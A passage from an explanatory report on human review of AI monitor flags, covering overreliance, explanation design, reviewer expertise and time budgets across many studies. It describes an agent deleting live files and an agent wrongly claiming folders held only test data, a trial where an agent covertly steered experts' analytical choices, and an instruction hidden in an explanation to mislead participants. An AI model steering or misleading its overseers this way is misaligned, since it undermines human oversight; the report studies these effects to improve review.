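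All the advice in the 2023 experiment was correct, so a physician who copied it without looking at the X-ray would have had a perfect score. Anything that made the advice more persuasive would therefore have improved the results. The marks may have helped people verify the diagnosis, or may have encouraged them to accept it without checking. To find out which, researchers would have to test the marks with wrong advice too.

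### When experience doesn't bring skill

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did include wrong advice in their study of tutoring, *AI Knows Best?*, and found that people with more professional experience were no better at the task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Good praise, by the guidelines they used, is specific and credits the student's effort more than talent. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the right answers.

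Everyone first completed a short training module on praise, then judged 20 responses on each of five screens. One screen had no AI advice, and another showed only the verdict of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The other three added to the verdict a written rationale, highlighting of the passages that the model identified as meeting the standard, or both. On every screen, the researchers arranged for the model to be correct for 16 of the 20 responses.

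The table gives the average accuracy of both groups and their correction rates, in per cent. In the row without AI, the correction rate is how often people were right on responses where the model would have been wrong.

| Screen | Accuracy, tutors | Accuracy, non-tutors | Correction rate, tutors | Correction rate, non-tutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6 | 71.4 | 48.4 | 46.4 |
| Verdict only | 70.3 | 74.2 | 34.0 | 24.5 |
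| Verdict and rationale | 72.6 | 74.8 | 25.0 | 20.3 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7 | 76.2 | 34.6 | 20.8 |
| Verdict, rationale and highlighting | 72.9 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 16.1 |

AI advice improved accuracy overall, but neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. Rationales, unlike highlighting, made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The non-tutors scored higher than the tutors because they followed the model more often, and it was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting its answer every time would have produced a higher score than either group achieved.

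On the first screen, the tutors judged praise no better than strangers who had just read the same guidelines, despite their professional training and experience. This is the most useful result for anyone choosing reviewers. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22. Their experience seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the model, but not much better at knowing when to disagree.

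That readiness is still useful. On the screen with both explanations, the accuracy formula implies that tutors accepted about 84 per cent of the model's correct answers and non-tutors about 92 per cent. Out of 100 items, tutors would wrongly reject about six more correct answers than non-tutors and catch between two and three more errors. If letting an error through is more than about two and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the tutors are the better reviewers despite their lower accuracy. In the file-deletion example, a missed harm was ten times as bad as a needless block.

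### Experience with AI

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, looked at whether people who know about AI read its explanations more critically. The 283 participants, recruited online, saw the grades, finances and family background of 15 Portuguese university students and predicted which would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. One group saw no explanation, and three others saw which facts had most influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

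People who reported experience with AI spent about as long on the suggestion and explanation as people who reported none. The estimated difference was 2 per cent, but the uncertainty range was wide, from 20 per cent less time to 30 per cent more. Self-rated knowledge of the subject made no clear difference either. Participants spent 46 per cent less time when the AI agreed with their first choice.

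In the later rounds, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it. Participants had little reason to read on, because the AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that item. They were also still fairly good at the task overall. Even so, screening reviewers by background may not be enough, because someone who knows how feature attribution works can't use that knowledge on an explanation they haven't read.

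Time is only a rough measure of critical reading, and a yes-or-no question about experience with AI doesn't distinguish people who chat with language models from people who train them. But specialists make mistakes too, and the previous section mentioned data scientists who over-trusted and misused SHAP. Machine learning knowledge is most useful to people who have the time and access to run tests on the model.

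### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The physicians and tutors worked on questions that had right answers. Many decisions in skilled work have several defensible answers, and so do some decisions about flags, such as whether a rare failure deserves an investigation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make such decisions themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

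The trial's participants were 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what causes what. All of them had passed a test of the subject and 90 per cent rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational Chinese account of the trial. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a more measured German report.

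Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to evaluate a farm advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all members or close it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. The board had not defined productivity.

The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything:

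- **Outcome:** whether to measure the crop per hectare or per unit of operating cost.
- **Method:** whether to compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed over the same period (a method called difference-in-differences), or to compare their levels directly and adjust for other differences.
- **Scope:** whether to estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the whole membership.
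- **Weighting:** whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

Both options were defensible in each case, but the choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put it on the other side of the board's threshold. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts knew or guessed that the agent had been given a side.

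On the four analytical choices, analysts sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the agent argued against a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

KIberblick reports that on 77 per cent of the choices, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, so there was usually no position to overturn. On 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom volunteered why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

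The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But the agent's sides on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers registered their main analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Neither point casts much doubt on the 86 per cent, which is too far from 50 to depend on the details of the analysis.

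Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent's advice every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

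The trial measured deference, and deferring didn't make an analyst wrong, because there was no incorrect answer to accept. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a rate of overreliance or a correction rate from the results. An analyst who heard a good argument and had no reason to prefer the alternative was sensible to accept it, but the researchers can't distinguish that analyst from one who simply went along.

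The analysts who used the agent also seem to have done sounder work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55 per cent of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But only 11 people worked without the agent, so the 55 per cent is six analyses, and 新智元 writes that they had chosen not to use AI. If so, they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or in how they work, and the gap can't confidently be credited to the agent.

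The analysts probably deferred more because the researchers told the agent to take sides and because the analysts, though they knew their methods, were new to farming. In Suresh and colleagues' terms, they had formal and instrumental knowledge of statistics but no knowledge of this workplace. Statistics can't determine whether a board cares more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. Someone who had sat through the cooperative's meetings might have had an opinion on that before the agent offered one.

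IT之家 reports that the agent's influence did not reliably fall with research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate effect. An agent that isn't told to take a side is not neutral either. In a separate check, such an agent picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, so many teams using one model could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

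This creates a problem for anyone who audits a review process by reading reviewers' written reasons. A well-argued note may repeat the monitor's rationale, and the reviewer may sincerely believe the judgement is their own. KIberblick notes that looking for mistakes won't reveal this influence, because there may be none. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) suggests instructing the agent to list each such choice and say why a competent analyst might decide differently. With that list, an auditor can at least ask whether the person who signed the decision considered the alternatives.

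### From the reviewer's knowledge to the screen

Together, these experiments suggest identifying the checks a decision requires and who can perform them before choosing a type of explanation. For the deleted files, suppose the reviewer knows Windows well, joined the company last week, and has never trained a model. The monitor has paused the agent partway through its work.

| Check | Knowledge needed | Can this reviewer do it? | What to do |
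|---|---|---|---|
| Are the files outside the test folder? | How junctions work and how to list their targets | Yes | Show the full path and a link to the folder listing |
| Did the developer want them deleted? | The project and its plans | No | Ask the developer while the agent stays paused |
| Can someone restore them? | The company's backup arrangements | No, but the answer is a simple fact | Have the system look up the latest backup and show its date |
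| Did the agent misread the junction or ignore an instruction? | Machine learning, with access to logs and a safe copy | No | Send it to the engineers and leave it off this screen |
| Does the case deserve a wider investigation? | The company's priorities | There may be no single right answer | Give it to the person responsible for those priorities |

The procedure behind the table has four steps.

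1. **List the checks.** Write down the decisions open to the reviewer and the facts that could change each one. If a fact could not move the reviewer across the action threshold or alter the choice to seek more information, take it off the list.
2. **Mark what this reviewer can do.** For each remaining check, name the knowledge, tools and access it takes. Then try the reviewer on a few cases with known answers. The tutors' professional training would have been a misleading guide to their skill at judging praise, and a doctor's low opinion of AI advice would have been a misleading guide to whether that doctor follows it.
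3. **Supply what is missing, if it is small.** A reviewer who could do the check with one more fact should get that fact, or a pointer to the right place. The marks on the X-rays are an example. Someone still has to test such pointers on cases where the advice is wrong.
4. **Reroute or drop the rest.** If a check matters and the reviewer can't do it, send it to a person or a tool that can. Then remove any explanation that served only that check.

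The rationales in the tutoring study made people more willing to accept wrong answers, and a paragraph about the agent's probable reasoning could do the same to a reviewer who can't test it. That paragraph should go to the engineers instead, along with the logs they need to check whether it is true.

Some questions have no right answer, so test cases can't show whether a reviewer handles them well. The organisation can settle some of these in advance with a rule, such as one requiring an investigation whenever live files are deleted. For the rest, it can name the person whose judgement it wants and have them write down their view before reading the monitor's output.

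The table also has to change with the reviewer. A long-serving colleague of the developer could immediately answer the questions about intentions and backups, but might need someone else to confirm where the junction led. If both people saw the same screen, each would have a check they can't do and an explanation they have to take on trust.

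## Fitting the explanation to the minutes available

Reviewers may not have time for every check on the screen, even if they know how to do them all. Time spent on one flag leaves less for the rest of the queue. An explanation that improves every decision a reviewer makes can therefore still lead to more missed harm over a day, if it slows the reviewer down and leaves more flags unreviewed.

### The arithmetic of a queue

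The figures in this example are invented. A monitor raises 600 flags a day, 60 of them on harmful outputs, and the reviewers have 1,800 minutes between them. At 3 minutes per flag, they can review the whole queue. If their correction rate is 70 per cent, they stop 42 harmful outputs.

Suppose a longer explanation raises the correction rate to 85 per cent, but each flag takes 5 minutes to review. The reviewers read 360 flags and leave 240 unread. If the flags arrive in random order, the 360 include about 36 harmful outputs, and the reviewers stop about 31 of them. Although they judge the flags they read more accurately, 11 more harmful outputs get through.

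When reviewers can't finish the queue, the number they stop is

q0 × *H* × *T* / (*t* × *N*),

where *H* is the number of harmful outputs, *T* the minutes available, *t* the minutes per flag and *N* the number of flags. Only q0 and *t* depend on the explanation, so what counts is the correction rate per minute. The longer explanation is worth having if 0.85 / *t* is greater than 0.70 / 3, which means

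*t* < 0.85 × 3 / 0.70 ≈ 3.6 minutes.

An improvement of 15 percentage points therefore justifies less than 40 extra seconds per flag. This limit applies only when reviewers don't have time to check every flag. With 3,000 minutes available, they could spend 5 minutes on each one and stop 51 harmful outputs.

The order of the queue can also reverse the result. Suppose the monitor puts the most worrying flags first, and the first 360 contain 54 of the 60 harmful outputs. Reviewers using the longer explanation would then stop about 46, more than the 42 they would stop by reading everything quickly. This works only if the first 360 contain at least 50 of the 60. The monitor must also rank unfamiliar kinds of harm well, because reviewers won't read anything it puts near the bottom.

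These totals assume that outputs go ahead if nobody reads their flags. If the system instead pauses each agent until someone reads its flag, the 240 unread flags let no harm through, but they hold up about 216 harmless tasks if the queue is in random order.

The example also makes the explanation look better than it may be, because it compares 5 minutes with an explanation to 3 minutes without one. Some of the improvement could come from the extra two minutes. A fairer measure is time-bounded usefulness, which compares the same reviewer's decisions with and without the explanation in the same amount of time. Measured by the correction rate, it is

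*U*(*t*) = q0 with the explanation in *t* minutes − q0 without it in *t* minutes.

If reviewers with 5 minutes and no explanation would reach 80 per cent, the explanation adds 5 percentage points at 5 minutes. At 3 minutes it could lower the result, because reading it would use up time they need for checking. Where needless blocks also do harm, the expected loss from both kinds of mistake can replace q0. To measure usefulness at different time budgets, an experiment has to vary both the explanation and the time, and few experiments vary both.

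### Aliens, medicines and a soft deadline

Researchers have more often varied the time while keeping the explanation the same. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, adapted the alien patients that Lage and colleagues had used. Participants read an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, then prescribed one medicine. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but weaker one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a weaker one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that led to its recommendation, so participants could check it against the rules.

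In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation and explanation along with each puzzle. A third had to answer before seeing them and could then revise, which is a form of cognitive forcing. A fourth got a random mix of the three conditions. Half the participants also saw a 60-second countdown on each puzzle, which turned red at zero but didn't stop them from continuing.

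The table gives average results without the timer and then with it. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or second-best.

| When the AI's answer appeared | Score, per cent | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66 → 51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 77 → 74 | 76 → 41 | 41 → 59 |
| After a first answer | 79 → 76 | 79 → 55 | 36 → 44 |
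| Random mix | 73 → 73 | 76 → 54 | 50 → 44 |

Without the timer, the point at which the AI's answer appeared made no significant difference. With the timer, people who saw it at the start were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than people who answered first, and scored about the same. But they accepted many more of its flawed answers, which measuring only speed and accuracy would not have shown.

Applying the queue formula at these speeds, a person who saw the AI's answer at the start would do about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, and a person who answered first would do about 22. With about 40 per cent of the recommendations flawed, each person would reject roughly five flawed answers. If the queue never empties, reviewers would therefore catch about the same number of errors under either arrangement, but they would get through more routine items if they saw the AI's answer first. If reviewers can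 finish the queue, they would catch more errors by answering first.

Seeing the AI's answer with the puzzle raised scores more under time pressure, by 23 points with a timer and 11 without. But every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanation contributed.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept up much the same pace without one. A manager who gives reviewers more time per flag after a busy month therefore can't assume that they will use it.

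People who accepted more of the AI's flawed answers in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles with the timer, the half of participants who overrelied more scored 55 per cent when they saw the AI's answer at the start and 70 per cent when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way, and were faster when they saw the AI's answer at the start. This analysis was exploratory and used only the group with the random mix, but it suggests slowing down particular reviewers on particular items instead of everyone. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify people who overrelied, so a team would have to use their decisions instead.

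### Whichever answer came first

Earlier studies disagree about whether people in a hurry rely on automated advice more or less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) distinguish two periods that may help explain the disagreement. People first work on a problem alone and give an initial answer, then weigh the AI's suggestion and give a final one. Participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated counts.

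People who had more time to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to stay with their first answer.

People in a hurry may keep whichever answer they had first, whether the AI's or their own, which would explain both these results and those from the alien puzzles. Anchoring, a possible cause of the errors in the apartment experiment, works similarly, in that people stop adjusting from their starting figure sooner when time is short. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and in the alien experiment overreliance rose somewhat under the timer even among people who had given their own answer before seeing the AI's.

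A reviewer who opens a flag normally sees the monitor's verdict first, so a rushed reviewer should be more likely to uphold the flag. But if nine flags in ten are false alarms, the reviewer may expect to dismiss the flag before reading anything. Rushing would then let harmful outputs through, and making the monitor's explanation more prominent might not help much.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

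These experiments mostly tested laypeople on unfamiliar puzzles. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) studied 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

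In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), the AI's estimate came with an explanation. The screen showed the tumour cell and the normal cell that the model had identified most confidently, and a switch added coloured dots to every cell it had counted. The researchers first calculated that a person would need about seven seconds to enter an estimate. People in a pilot study found that too short, so the researchers set the countdown to ten seconds, the average time of the fastest pilot participant. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone, but specialists could still enter an answer after the countdown ended.

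Working alone, the specialists were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The AI therefore appeared to help more under time pressure, as it did with the aliens, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Pathologists also use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a DNA test, which in this case needs 25 per cent. The AI was less helpful for this decision. In 38 of 560 assessments, specialists who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the threshold, where the AI's estimate also fell. In 29, they changed from wrong to right when the AI was correct. Slightly more decisions therefore changed for the worse than for the better, even though the average error fell.

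Specialists made 19 changes for the worse with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because a specialist may give a different estimate when looking at the same image two weeks later. The experiment had no group that did both rounds without the AI.

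A later analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), treated each final estimate as a weighted mix of the specialist's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the specialist's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

The specialists also relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one. Time pressure slightly weakened this tendency, perhaps because people in a hurry paid less attention to whether the AI agreed with them. The countdown barely changed their confidence, which averaged 3.65 out of 5 without it and 3.63 with it. Asking reviewers how sure they feel may therefore not reveal that they have too little time.

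In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found something similar over a much longer period. They gave 40 developers either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools. From recordings of each session, they estimated how many steps the work would have taken without AI. The tools saved an estimated 45 per cent of those steps with the one-hour limit and 31 per cent with the four-hour limit. The two groups reported almost the same mental effort.

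Countdowns create artificial time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel rushed because of the number of cases waiting, not because each case has a timer. Reviewers with a long queue can spend less time on easy items and more on hard ones, but a fixed countdown prevents this.

### Changing the deadline and the explanation

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) comes closest to measuring how useful explanations are when time is limited, because it varied both the time and the explanation. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. One group saw no explanation, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw a rationale written by ChatGPT. The AI was right about half of the reviews.

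For some of the reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, down from about 30 when they had no deadline. If a team sets a limit at its reviewers' usual average, they may spend a third less time on each decision than the team intended.

Overall, people were more accurate with rationales than with highlighting or no explanation. But under the deadline, people who saw rationales became worse at both switching to correct advice and resisting wrong advice. When Haduong and Smith analysed all the groups and kinds of pressure together, only the effect on resisting wrong advice was clear. People who saw rationales also tended to do worse on both measures when they lost money for each wrong answer.

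On this evidence, a deadline can make a useful rationale less useful. But a hotel review contains little that a reader can check, and ChatGPT could have written a rationale for either answer. A deadline could matter less or more to a reviewer who can follow a link to a folder listing, depending on whether there is time to open the link.

### Time measured without a limit

Other researchers timed people but set no time limit. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) did this with a task close to flag review in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject each of nine proposed changes to Python code. An AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended an answer.

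Everyone used three versions of the system. One gave only the recommendation. Another added review comments, which averaged 320 words. The fullest version also highlighted the relevant code, and people could move the cursor over a highlight to read a detailed explanation. Those explanations added another 473 words on average.

| What people saw | Trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI, per cent | Average seconds per change |
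|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67 | 164 |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89 | 148 |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77 | 166 |

People trusted the fullest explanation most but followed the middle one most often. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gave people more to disagree with. One participant thought the AI's argument was plausible but contradicted its conclusion, and so accepted a change the AI had recommended rejecting. This counted as a mistake because the AI's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had decided. Such disagreement could be valuable when an AI is wrong, but the experiment had no such cases.

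The experiment had only 34 participants, so the drop in agreement from the middle version to the fullest could be due to chance. A programming error also kept the three versions from appearing equally often with each code change. The differences in time were not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer explanations take more time to review.

At 240 words a minute, a common estimate for ordinary prose, the comments alone would take 80 seconds to read and the fullest version about 200. People using the fullest version spent 166 seconds on average, including the time to read the code and write a reason for their decision. Most of them must have skimmed or skipped much of the explanation, and reviewers with 3 minutes per flag would have to do the same.

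Spillner and colleagues also measured time without limiting it in their experiment on student dropouts, and many participants spent only a few seconds on the explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), another experiment without a reported deadline, people took much longer with the most persuasive explanations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In a long queue, reviewers who took that extra time would get through fewer cases without judging them more accurately. None of these three experiments shows how the explanations would perform under a deadline, because people without a time limit can make up for a slow explanation by spending longer on it.

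### Setting a time budget

Reading an explanation and checking it are separate tasks, and a team should time them separately. The review software can record when a reviewer opens an item, opens a source, returns from it and decides. The time before the first source is roughly reading time, and the time spent in sources is roughly checking time. For the deleted files, the results might look like this, again with invented figures:

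| On the screen | Reading | Checking | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full path, with a link to the folder listing | 5 seconds | 40 seconds | Keep |
| Sentence saying that a link leads out of the test folder | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | Keep |
| Date of the latest backup | 5 seconds | None needed | Keep |
| Paragraph on why the agent may have made the mistake | 40 seconds | Not possible here | Cut |
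| Question to the developer about whether the files were wanted | 5 seconds | 20 minutes or more | Send to a slower queue |

The three items to keep take 85 seconds, which leaves 95 of the 180 seconds available for the transcript and the decision. Also keeping the paragraph, which this reviewer can neither check nor use, would leave less than a minute.

A team can find such passages by looking for text that reviewers spend time on but that never leads them to open a source or change a decision. It should then remove the text and check whether reviewers make worse decisions on cases with known answers. A short reading time isn't enough reason to cut something, since the backup date in the table takes five seconds to read and could change the decision by itself. In the dropout experiment, Spillner and colleagues found that participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw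 the AI's suggestion, and even people who only glanced at the explanations seemed to take the task seriously.

The average time is a poor guide to the budget, because a few reviewers or items can take far longer than the rest. In the code-review experiment, times with the fullest version ranged from 12 seconds to more than 19 minutes. A better starting point is enough time for reviewers to finish the necessary checks on most items, perhaps nine in ten. The team should then track how long reviewers take, since people may rush to finish well inside a limit.

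Some items will still be unresolved when the time runs out. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the evidence and explanation disappeared after five minutes, and participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Running out of time therefore didn't force them to guess. In flag review, a slower queue for unresolved items can serve the same purpose.

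The slower queue needs its own share of the minutes. Suppose reviewers spend 2 minutes on each of the 600 flags, which takes 1,200 minutes. The remaining 600 minutes are enough for 60 items at 10 minutes each, so reviewers can send one flag in ten to the slower queue. If they block 30 of the 60 harmful outputs immediately and send on another 20, and the slower reviewers block 18 of those, they block 48 in total. That is more than the 42 from reading everything at the same speed or the 46 from the ranked queue.

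The gain disappears if reviewers pass on too many flags. If they send 120 to the slower queue, including the same 20 harmful outputs, the slower reviewers get through only half of the flags that day and stop about 9 harmful outputs, for a total of 39. To prevent this, the team can require reviewers to name the missing check when they pass on a flag. For the deleted files, the reviewer would write that the folder listing confirms the files were live and that only the developer's answer is missing. The next reviewer then doesn't have to repeat the first check, and the agent stays paused until the developer replies.

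## How explanations lead reviewers to accept wrong answers

A reviewer with the time and knowledge to check a flag may still not check it if the explanation seems good enough. Suppose the agent that deleted the live files had first written, "These folders contain only temporary test data." The reviewer could find out in under a minute that this is wrong by opening a folder listing. If the reviewer reads the sentence and lifts the block without looking, the explanation may have been worse than none.

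Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations lead reviewers to accept wrong answers. Reviewers may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, even an uninformative explanation would make them accept more answers, and the effect would fade once they had seen the system fail. Reviewers may also mistake fluent prose for a good argument because it is easy to read. In that case, explanations should make them more confident, and prose should mislead them more than a number or a heatmap. Finally, reviewers may accept answers to save effort, since checking takes much longer. Overreliance should then grow as checking gets harder and shrink when mistakes have consequences for the reviewer.

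The remedy depends on why a reviewer accepts a wrong answer. Reviewers who overrate the agent's competence need to see its track record, while those who are saving effort need a quicker way to check its answers. It also matters whether reviewers are following the explanation or only the answer that comes with it.

### An AI no better than the people using it

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier experiments where explanations seemed to help, the AI was usually far more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, as in the X-ray experiment where all the advice was correct.

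Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants through Mechanical Turk, and screening left about 100 for each version of the interface on each task. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI classified about 84 per cent of these correctly. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and the AI answered about 65 per cent of these correctly.

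Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, it was a one- or two-sentence argument for whichever answer the AI had picked. The researchers took the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote the ones for wrong answers themselves.

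On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighting that explained the answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the tasks. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

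The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of those errors were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of people working on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 per cent for beer reviews and 11 per cent for the LSAT. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only one possible reason.

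On the beer reviews, 53 per cent of people found the researchers' own highlighting useful and 38 per cent found the AI's useful, in versions of the screen that were otherwise the same. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. A team that asks reviewers which explanation they prefer may therefore choose one that doesn't make them more accurate.

### Clinicians and a model that looked at the wrong thing

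Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model's predictions are based on bad reasons. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with X-rays and test results. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to Miliard's *JAMA research*, two of the cases came without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions, and three with a biased model's.

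The researchers had deliberately trained the biased models to use irrelevant facts. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw a heatmap, a form of feature attribution that marks the parts of the X-ray the model used.

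Without AI, clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased models by 2.3 points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. An e-HAIL article with the same title as Malcom and Smith's describes a patient who did not have pneumonia. The model had predicted pneumonia from signs of age such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, even though the heatmap clearly marked areas outside the lungs.

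The heatmaps in this experiment did not add to the harm that the biased predictions did on their own, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations cause overreliance, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. The heatmaps also failed to do what people hoped, which was to make clinicians reject a prediction when they saw the marks on the bones. To reject it, a clinician has to know that the heatmap shows what the model used, notice that the marked area has nothing to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is worthless. A reviewer who sees an irrelevant folder name highlighted in a transcript has to take the same steps.

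Reviews of the research find little average benefit from adding explanations to predictions. Schemmer and colleagues concluded in a 2022 meta-analysis that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase could easily be due to chance. As with the beer reviewers, we can't tell from these averages whether people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

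### Plain prose, persuasive prose and probabilities

Language models can now write a fluent rationale for any answer, so several experiments in 2026 tested prose explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, published in May, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o also predicted each case and was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction, while the others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

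People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanations than when they saw only its prediction. The persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive ones had no significant effect, perhaps because their exaggerated and manipulative language put people off. Accuracy was much the same in all four groups. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because the explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. A team therefore can't make explanations safe just by removing persuasive language, because the neutral ones had the clearest effect on reliance.

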